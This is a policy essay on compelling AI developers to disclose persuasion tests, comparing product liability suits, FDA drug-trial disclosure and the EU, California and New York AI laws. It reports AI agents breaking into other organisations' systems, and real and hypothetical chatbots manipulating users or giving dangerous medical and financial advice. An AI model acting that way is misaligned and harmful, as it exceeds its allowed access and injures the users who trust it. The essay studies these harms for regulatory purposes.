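Some recent cases resemble Dana's more closely. A couple whose daughter had epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Both cases are about bad advice, though, and a test of persuasiveness might not have revealed the danger. People may follow dangerous instructions because they asked for help and trusted the answer, even if the model didn't try to persuade them.

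### What the social media trials brought out

The social media cases have gone further than the chatbot cases, and two reached verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM sued over a social media addiction that, by her account, began in childhood and made her mental health problems worse. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and that Meta appealed in July. *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026) reports that YouTube has also appealed.

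KGM's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback because a 1996 federal law protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Conway drew a similar distinction between an app's design and its ideas. This distinction may be easier to draw for social media than for chatbots. A court can discuss endless scrolling without discussing any particular post, but a chatbot's persuasiveness is much harder to separate from its words.

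The other verdict came from New Mexico, where the state had sued Meta. The jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

In a federal trial that opened in California in August, a lawyer for more than two dozen states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health, according to Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. Eight days later it agreed to settle claims by 47 states and to add stronger protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion. Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether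 Meta had hidden evidence of harm.

Meta settled with a plaintiff in October during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

Lawsuits have also revealed studies that Meta had not published. Court filings describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. The public learned about the study when the filings were released in November 2025, five years later. This is close to the situation in the invented pension study.

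### A warning is different from a test report

Suppose the start-up had shown Dana this message: "AI companions have led some people with depression to stop taking their medicine. If yours discourages you from taking medicine, stop using it and call your doctor." That might well have satisfied the duty to warn, but it doesn't mention the study or give its result, its method or any threshold the developer applied. The duty exists to help people avoid a danger, which they can often do without seeing the measurements.

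People sometimes need to know how large the danger is. In Borel's case, the judges relied on an earlier decision about a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. The manufacturer had to provide "full disclosure of the existence and extent of the risk involved", so that people could decide whether to accept it. By the same reasoning, a court might expect Dana's warning to say that the risk of skipping medication more than doubled, but it would have little reason to demand the rest of the report.

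Product liability law also depends on injured people bringing claims, so a regulator that wants to compare two models can't use it to get the test results, and neither can a researcher who doubts a developer's method. If the companion had made people lonelier without causing an injury that courts recognise, the study could stay secret indefinitely.

A lawsuit can produce far more information than a warning. Once Dana's case is under way, her lawyers can demand relevant documents from the developer, including the full study and internal emails about it. But they may have to keep these confidential, and a settlement can prevent a public trial. The information that does become public is also selective, because companies tend to volunteer the flattering results and claimants' lawyers present the most damaging ones. A regulator judging a model's overall risk would want to see both.

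The delay is a bigger problem for AI than for asbestos, which remained much the same product for decades. If a persuasion study took as long to emerge as Project Mercury did, the model it described would probably have been obsolete for years. The study might still help Dana win her case, but it would come too late for a bank choosing between current models.

Liability has an advantage over publication because a developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to make its model less dangerous. A developer that only had to publish its companion study could keep selling the model unchanged. Liability has this effect only if injured people suspect the model and can find enough evidence to sue.

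### Europe's new rules on evidence

The European Union has tried to make that evidence easier to get. Its new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so if Dana lived in Dublin, she wouldn't have to argue about whether an app counts as one.

She might still have to argue over whether the directive covers the content of the conversations. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product and gives e-books and media files as examples. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's reply is information in one sense, but it also comes from software that a company designed to behave in a certain way.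 Courts will have to decide whether to treat the reply as information or as part of how the software works.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Dana couldn't use it to recover the $2,400. For harm it does cover, she could sue both the developer and the start-up, because the maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A court deciding whether the app was defective would consider its warnings, its foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it was meant for. A warning wouldn't necessarily protect the companies, because under the directive, listing everything that might go wrong doesn't by itself make a defective product safe.

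The rules on evidence matter most here. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technical complexity of the case would make it excessively difficult to prove.

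American claimants can already demand documents, so this is a bigger change for European countries whose courts have had narrower powers to order disclosure. Dana could use it to obtain the companion study, but she would first have to show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with her chat history, her medical records and published research on similar models. The court would order the developer to disclose the study to her, not to the public. The presumption also gives companies more reason to hand over tests than to run them. If the developer had run none, Dana might still benefit from the rule on complex cases.

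### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability law for AI. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main disputes in Garcia's case. People could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design or a failure to warn, and federal and state attorneys general could sue too. A deployer could also be liable, for instance if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

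The bill defines harm more broadly than most product liability law, including financial injury, emotional distress, and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Dana might therefore recover the money she spent on gifts. Of all the provisions in these laws, the one on distorted behaviour comes closest to treating manipulation itself as an injury, although it would require a change in behaviour and not just in belief.

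If the pension customers were American, they might also have a claim, because they lost money. To bring it, they would first have to suspect that the chatbot had steered them. The bill would give them a right to sue, but it wouldn't require the developer to publish the study that could show them they had a reason to.

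## What does drug regulation show about compelled disclosure?

An American drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results before it can sell a new drug, so disclosure doesn't depend on someone being injured and suing. Researchers have compared the FDA's files with what companies published voluntarily, and the two differ a great deal.

### From trial to label

Suppose a company has a new drug for depression. After laboratory and animal tests, it gives the drug to a small number of people to check that it is safe (phase 1). It then runs larger trials to test whether it works (phases 2 and 3). In a typical trial of this kind, the comparison group gets a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who is in which group.

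Before each trial, a drug company sends the FDA a protocol that fixes the main outcome and the method of analysis. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results it got by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse for themselves. This stops companies from choosing the most favourable trials or outcomes afterwards, according to *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008).

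If the FDA finds the drug safe and effective for a particular use, the company and the agency negotiate a label, which is a long document for doctors. According to FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), the agency approves the label based on its own thorough analysis of the application. Federal rules, including 21 CFR 201.57, fix the headings and their order (eCFR, the government's online edition). The headings include approved uses, doses, warnings, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The worst dangers, especially those that could kill or seriously injure someone, go in a boxed warning near the top.

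Trials can miss rare dangers. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing a case. Companies must therefore keep sending the FDA safety data after approval. A federal rule, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, also requires them to update the drug's label when new information makes it inaccurate or misleading.

### Who answers for the label

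Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method called IV push. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, for failing to give a stronger warning. Wyeth argued that it couldn't be liable under state law because the FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). It held that the manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times", and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

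Ten years later the court explained when a manufacturer can blame the regulator. Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax went on sale in 1995 with no warning about an unusual kind of thigh fracture, because the risk was then speculative. Stronger evidence later emerged, and the FDA ordered a warning in 2011. Patients with these fractures sued, and Merck replied that the FDA would have rejected an earlier warning. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), this defence requires evidence that the company fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one.

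A company that keeps a worrying study from the FDA therefore risks losing its defence in court, so it has a reason to report fully even if nobody fines it. AI developers have no such incentive for persuasion studies, because no agency approves their warnings. For drugs, Breyer (2009) noted in his concurrence in Wyeth v. Levine that lawsuits can encourage manufacturers to disclose risks but can also interfere with the FDA's choice of which cautions a label should contain.

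### What companies published when they could choose

For decades, companies had to send their trials to the FDA but could choose which to submit to medical journals. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records with the journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. In 2022, a team that again included Turner made the same comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

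| Drugs and the FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published in a misleadingly positive way | Unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

A doctor who read every published trial of the older drugs would have thought 94% had succeeded. The FDA's figure was 51%. In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the main outcome in the protocol, and the authors presented another result as if it were the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the failed result.

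Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the gap between the average improvement on the drug and on placebo, divided by how widely patients' results varied. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% larger. The journals overstated the effect of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. Companies may not deserve all the blame, because the researchers couldn't tell whether journals had rejected an unpublished trial or nobody had submitted it.

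The record for the newer drugs was better. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that the share of negative trials published accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. (The 11% is based on a slightly different count of the older trials than the table uses.) Journals overstated the average effect of the newer drugs by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older ones. For the two newest drugs, every published report agreed with the FDA.

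The 2022 paper lists public registration numbers for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published, although two appeared only in a misleading joint article. Six of the other eight never appeared in a journal. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to hide a trial once the public knows it exists. But five of the six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could explain most of the pattern. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also have made companies more open.

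### Study 329

A company can also mislead people with a trial it does publish. In 2001 a journal article on Study 329, a trial by the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), reported that the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) was safe and effective for 12- to 18-year-olds. According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the trial had failed to show that the drug worked in this age group, and GSK had not made available the data from two other trials that failed. The FDA had never approved Paxil for patients under 18. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to misbranding Paxil, as part of a settlement that also covered other drugs.

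Three years later, independent researchers published *Restoring Study 329*, a new analysis of the original data. It found that patients' depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on an older antidepressant and 9.1 on placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance. It also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine. The researchers had the original case forms for about a third of the 275 participants. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the forms let them correct events the company had misclassified, such as suicidality recorded as "mood lability".

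The journal did not attach a formal note of concern to the article until September 2025, as Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reported. The following March, a judge dismissed a lawsuit to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

If the law had only required GSK to publish the trial, the 2001 article might have satisfied it. Readers needed the protocol and the data to discover that the article was wrong. A developer's summary of a persuasion test could mislead readers in the same way.

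### A public register with a deadline

The FDA's files were complete, but doctors rarely saw them. For eight of the older antidepressants, Turner et al. used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. Congress tried to make more of this information public with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007.

For many trials of drugs and medical devices, the law requires whoever runs the trial to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Summary results are due within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, though the deadline can be later if the FDA has not yet approved the product. Phase 1 drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments are exempt, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. The law would not cover an experiment on a chatbot's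 power to change political opinions.

People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, and the government's rule clarifying this didn't take effect until 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for only 40.9% of the trials, and had reported them at all for 63.8%.

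Companies were more likely to report results on time than universities and hospitals, and organisations with many trials were far more likely to do so than those with few. Trials run by the US government had the lowest rate of any group, with 31.4% reported on time. Once a deadline had passed, however, a company's trial was more likely than others to remain unreported. Companies may have been holding back bad results, but DeVito and colleagues didn't compare how often good and bad results were reported.

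Many trial results still go unreported. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not completed a quality check. The FDA found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed. This figure may not be comparable with the 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' study. The FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined, according to *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding.

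Enforcement has been weak. The FDA can fine an offender about $10,000 a day, or more than $3.6 million for a trial whose data is a year overdue. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, reports that since 2013 the agency has sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices but imposed no fines.

These two American duties carry different penalties. A company that doesn't send its trial results to the FDA can't sell the drug, but one that doesn't post them on the public website will probably get a letter at worst. Researchers treat the FDA's files as a complete record of the trials, while more than a third of the results due on the website were missing. Even the FDA has less control over disclosure once a drug is on sale. Between 2001 and 2007, GSK left certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia out of its required reports. It pleaded guilty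 to this in the 2012 case.

### Where the comparison holds

Drug companies and AI developers both run experiments whose results they can keep private. Patients and chatbot users can learn little about those results from their own experience. In Study 329, patients on placebo improved by 9.1 points, so a teenager who felt much better after taking Paxil could not know whether the pill had helped. Similarly, someone who changes pension funds after talking to a chatbot cannot know whether they would have changed without the conversation.

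Both kinds of company can also mislead people without falsifying anything, by publishing only some of their results. Suppose the developer in the invented pension study runs the experiment five times, and the new model's true advantage over the old one is 12 percentage points. With 500 people in each group, chance typically moves a result by about 3 points. If the developer publishes only the lowest result, the published advantage will average about 8.5 points, and readers would underestimate the difference by nearly a third.

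Persuasion results could be biased in either direction. A drug company nearly always gains if its drug looks more effective, but an AI developer may want a high score or a low one, depending on its customers. A regulator therefore can't correct for selective publication by assuming the published figure is always too low.

There is no evidence that AI developers hide persuasion results as often as drug companies hid failed antidepressant trials. But such evidence would be hard to get, because no authority has a full set of persuasion tests to compare with the published ones. Turner and colleagues could measure publication bias in antidepressant trials only because the FDA had the results of the unpublished ones.

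### Where it breaks down

Repeating a drug trial costs far more than repeating a persuasion experiment on a released model, which outsiders can do for a few thousand pounds. Nobody could ethically rerun Study 329 now that paroxetine's risks to teenagers are known. Patients therefore depend on a drug company's original data far more than a bank depends on a developer's persuasion study. The drug comparison is strongest for models that outsiders can't yet test.

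A drug also has a recommended dose. In the 2022 follow-up, the exaggeration in the journals disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. So the choice of dose affects the result even for drugs, but the FDA has decided which doses matter. Nobody has decided whether normal use of a chatbot is ten minutes on one afternoon or an hour every night for a year.

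The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, such as treating depression in adults, and the evidence has to fit those uses. But the same AI model may recommend pension funds and argue about immigration, and its persuasiveness varies with the topic and the country. Its persuasiveness also depends on the deployer's instructions, whereas pharmacists don't normally alter the chemistry of the pills they sell.

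A drug's composition also stays much the same for years, and a manufacturer can't change it significantly without involving the FDA. AI models change much faster. If AI developers had the same one-year deadline as clinical trials for reporting results, Google could have waited to publish its Gemini 3 Pro results until long after it released the model's successor.

The most important difference is that AI developers don't need anyone's approval of their persuasion tests. The FDA can insist on adequate trials, reject a poor method and refuse permission to sell a drug. In the United States, no regulator requires a persuasion trial before a developer releases a model, or routinely checks the data from any trials developers choose to run. A law that copied only the labelling requirement for drugs would make developers summarise evidence that might not exist and that nobody had verified.

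### What carries over best

Registration carries over best, because a developer can file a plan for a persuasion test even though a model has no fixed dose or approved use. In the pension case, the plan would name the two models and give the number of participants, the instructions to each model, the leaflet that the comparison group reads and the main outcome, which is the share of people who choose the expensive fund. If the developer left the study out of its system card, outsiders would know that a result was missing. If it reported only that customers had enjoyed the conversation, outsiders could see that it had switched outcomes.

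The register would also make silence easier to interpret, since customers could see whether a developer had tested its model. It would need stricter deadlines than ClinicalTrials.gov. Developers should file before the experiment starts, because a quick online study could be over within the 21 days that the drug law allows. Results should be due by the model's release, or within weeks of any later test.

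Deciding which tests a developer should register is harder. A company may run dozens of small experiments on its own chatbot each month, and a register full of them would be useless. American law avoids some of this problem by exempting phase 1 trials. A similar exemption for exploratory persuasion tests would create a loophole, because a developer could try ten versions of a test in private and register only the one its model was sure to pass. One remedy would be to require the developer to list any earlier tests of the same model when it registers the final one.

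Registration could also discourage testing, for the reasons economists give about disclosure laws in general. Unless the law also required a test, an AI developer could respond by not testing, which drug companies can't do because they can't sell a drug without running trials.

Full reporting to an authority would do more to expose misleading results, as the data from Study 329 did, but it is harder to apply to AI. The authority would need staff who could reanalyse an experiment and some power over developers that refused to cooperate. Fines might be enough if the authority actually imposed them. A confidential report would also leave other people uninformed unless the authority acted on it. For example, the FDA had the results of the failed antidepressant trials, while doctors read journals in which nearly every trial appeared successful.

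Labels are the part of drug regulation that carries over least well to AI models. Doctors can use a drug label because it describes a stable product in a known use, and because they have the training to apply it to a patient. A bank could do little with a general statement that a model is "highly persuasive", because it wouldn't know how the current version performs in its own service. Two labelling rules would still be useful in a report to the bank. Drug companies must base a label on human data whenever possible and identify any conclusions that rest on animal data, and a developer could have to follow the same rule for results from AI-simulated people. Drug companies must also correct a label that becomes inaccurate, and a developer could have to do the same for its report when it releases a new version of the model.

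## Which AI laws already reach persuasion tests?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the FDA's demand for trial results. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the serious risks those models pose to society. Most large Western developers have agreed to count manipulation among those risks and to send their test results to a regulator. California and New York also require large developers to report on risk, but both states define it so narrowly that hardly any persuasion study would count.

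### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
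- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The hypothetical pension study would be good evidence on the third point, because it shows that the new model changes what people choose, but it doesn't help with the first, because it didn't record how the model persuaded them. A bank whose chatbot sells expensive funds by inventing a midnight deadline may be breaking the law, if the extra fees are large enough to count as significant harm, but a bank whose chatbot sells just as many by accurately describing their past returns is not.

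The ban covers selling such a system as well as using it, but it doesn't require anyone to run a persuasion test or report one, so enforcement depends on someone suspecting the system first. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office shares the job of enforcing the ban with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. Many national governments missed the August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission which office would be its point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

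### Europe's duty to assess manipulation

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention persuasion.

The detail comes from a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as helping someone to carry out a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across a large population or among people who make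 important decisions. This can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The chapter singles out conversations with several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

This differs from the ban in two ways. It covers what a model could do, even if nobody has been harmed. It also applies only to manipulation at scale, so a chatbot that manipulates one user wouldn't qualify unless the same model could manipulate a great many people.

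Signatories must define measurable levels of each of the four risks and run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code lists large enough samples and adequate statistical power as signs of good work. Google's release test of Gemini 3 Pro might not meet that standard, because it could have missed a gap of ten points or more between two models. But the Code doesn't require human participants, and it lists simulations among the acceptable methods.

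The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the one relevant to persuasion tests. The word game xAI uses as a persuasion test is hard to call state of the art, although the company may have sent the AI Office something better than it published.

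OpenAI's signature is more surprising because it came a few months after the company removed persuasion from its own safety framework. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign, in the summer of 2025. As a signatory, it has to assess its most advanced models in Europe for manipulation, though the public can't see how it does so.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). The big Chinese developers haven't signed either. These companies must still obey Article 55, but they can propose their own way of complying, which needn't make assessing manipulation mandatory.

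### What the regulator gets and what the public gets

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also justify the decision to go ahead. The developer can't redact any of this unless its country's national security law requires it to.

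Because of the word "all", a developer that ran the pension study five times would have to report all five results, not just the lowest. If a developer deliberately changes a released model so much that its old safety case no longer holds, for instance by further post-training, the Code also requires it to update the report before releasing the new version.

The main weakness is that the test results could arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late. Until then, it only has to explain why it went ahead with the release and describe any wider changes in risk.

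The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they are the first to judge whether it is necessary. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary then has to give only a high-level description of the results, and a sentence like "the model remained below our threshold" would probably be enough.

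Developers do not have to provide a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than an accepted older model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different danger and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

This exemption works poorly for persuasion because general test scores are a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. It also favours developers that know less about their models. In the pension case, the developer has measured a 12-point increase over the old model and would find it hard to call the new one similarly safe. If it had run only a quick automated benchmark, it might have been able to claim the exemption honestly. Signatories must evaluate every new model for manipulation, but the exemption gives them a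 reason to test less thoroughly.

The Code could help independent researchers more than the public. Unless a model is similarly safe, a signatory must look for qualified outside evaluators to test it before release. After release, it must give enough of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Researchers could then test the kinds of propaganda that released models refuse to write. The signatory can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings and can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

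### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mills (2026) gives the date as 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

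The most prominent cases so far are about hacking. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

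The EU may check models for other risks before persuasion, because the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself. It could do this for persuasion fairly cheaply by repeating a developer's experiment on the released model.

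The EU has also amended the Act, mainly by postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI systems intended to influence how people vote. The makers of these systems will have to document and test them. Xinhua reports that the rules for some high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. The EU did not postpone the duties on manipulation for general-purpose models.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

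California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of that risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments that cover their internal use of models.

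Everything therefore depends on what counts as catastrophic. The definition in *California SB 53* has two parts. First, the model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Second, the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
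- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "including theft by false pretense"
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the types of conduct, but some summaries don't make this clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, lists them together as if any one were enough.

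Suppose a million customers ask the bank's chatbot about pensions. The new model would send 120,000 more of them to the expensive fund than the old one did, based on the study's figures. If each of those extra customers eventually loses $10,000 in fees, the total is $1.2 billion, which is over the limit. The bank could argue that so many separate sales aren't a single incident. The claim still fails on the second part, because persuading people to buy a legal product isn't theft, and the bank told the model to do it.

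A propaganda campaign that provoked a riot and killed 60 people would also probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because spreading propaganda isn't on the law's list of covered conduct. The law seems to cover persuasion only through "theft by false pretense". If a model could run investment frauds by itself and take more than $1 billion in one scheme, its ability to deceive victims would be part of a catastrophic risk, and its developer would have to summarise any assessment of that risk.

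The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the pension developer announced that its new model was no more persuasive than the old one, the statement would be false, but it wouldn't be about catastrophic risk.

Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's California framework includes thresholds for influence campaigns, so a false account of how it applied them might break the law. Anthropic could argue that the law doesn't cover this part of its framework. A developer that leaves persuasion out of its framework avoids this risk, so a law meant to encourage openness may discourage developers from including it.

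### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they define large developers as those with revenue above $500 million, as California does, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

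Like SB 53, the act is about catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts it with the many state laws on bias and consumer deception. So the pension study would probably fall outside the act too.

New York may have more room to change this. The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has more reason than an emergency services office to care how well a model sells financial products. It would still have to tie any requirement for persuasion tests to the act's purposes.

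### Laws on AI companions

Laws on companion chatbots come closer to addressing the harms that persuasion can cause, but they don't require tests of how persuasive a model is. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, these companies must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York requires companion apps to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human.

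Neither law would have revealed the hypothetical study in which a companion chatbot made people with depression more likely to skip their medication, because the duties fall on whoever runs the app and the developer has the study. A count of crisis referrals also leaves out users whom a chatbot talked into something that didn't lead to a referral.

China's internet regulator has targeted manipulation more explicitly. In December 2025 it published draft rules for human-like AI services that would ban emotional manipulation and tricks that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, it would also have to file a security assessment with the provincial authorities. The assessment would cover matters such as how long people use the service and how it handles users in crisis, but the draft didn't require an experiment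 with a comparison group.

### Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against almost any kind of deceptive or unfair business practice. If the pension developer told customers that its model gave neutral financial guidance, the study would be strong evidence of deception. The FTC can also treat an omission as deceptive if it makes another statement misleading. A developer that says nothing about persuasion faces much less risk of a deception claim.

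The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything, and this power may matter more. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children. It could ask for persuasion studies in the same way. But such orders depend on what the commissioners decide to investigate, so a developer can't know in advance whether it will have to hand over a particular test.

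The federal government has tried to limit what states can require. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. In December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. But if a national standard replaced the state ones and didn't cover persuasion, states might no longer be able to add it.

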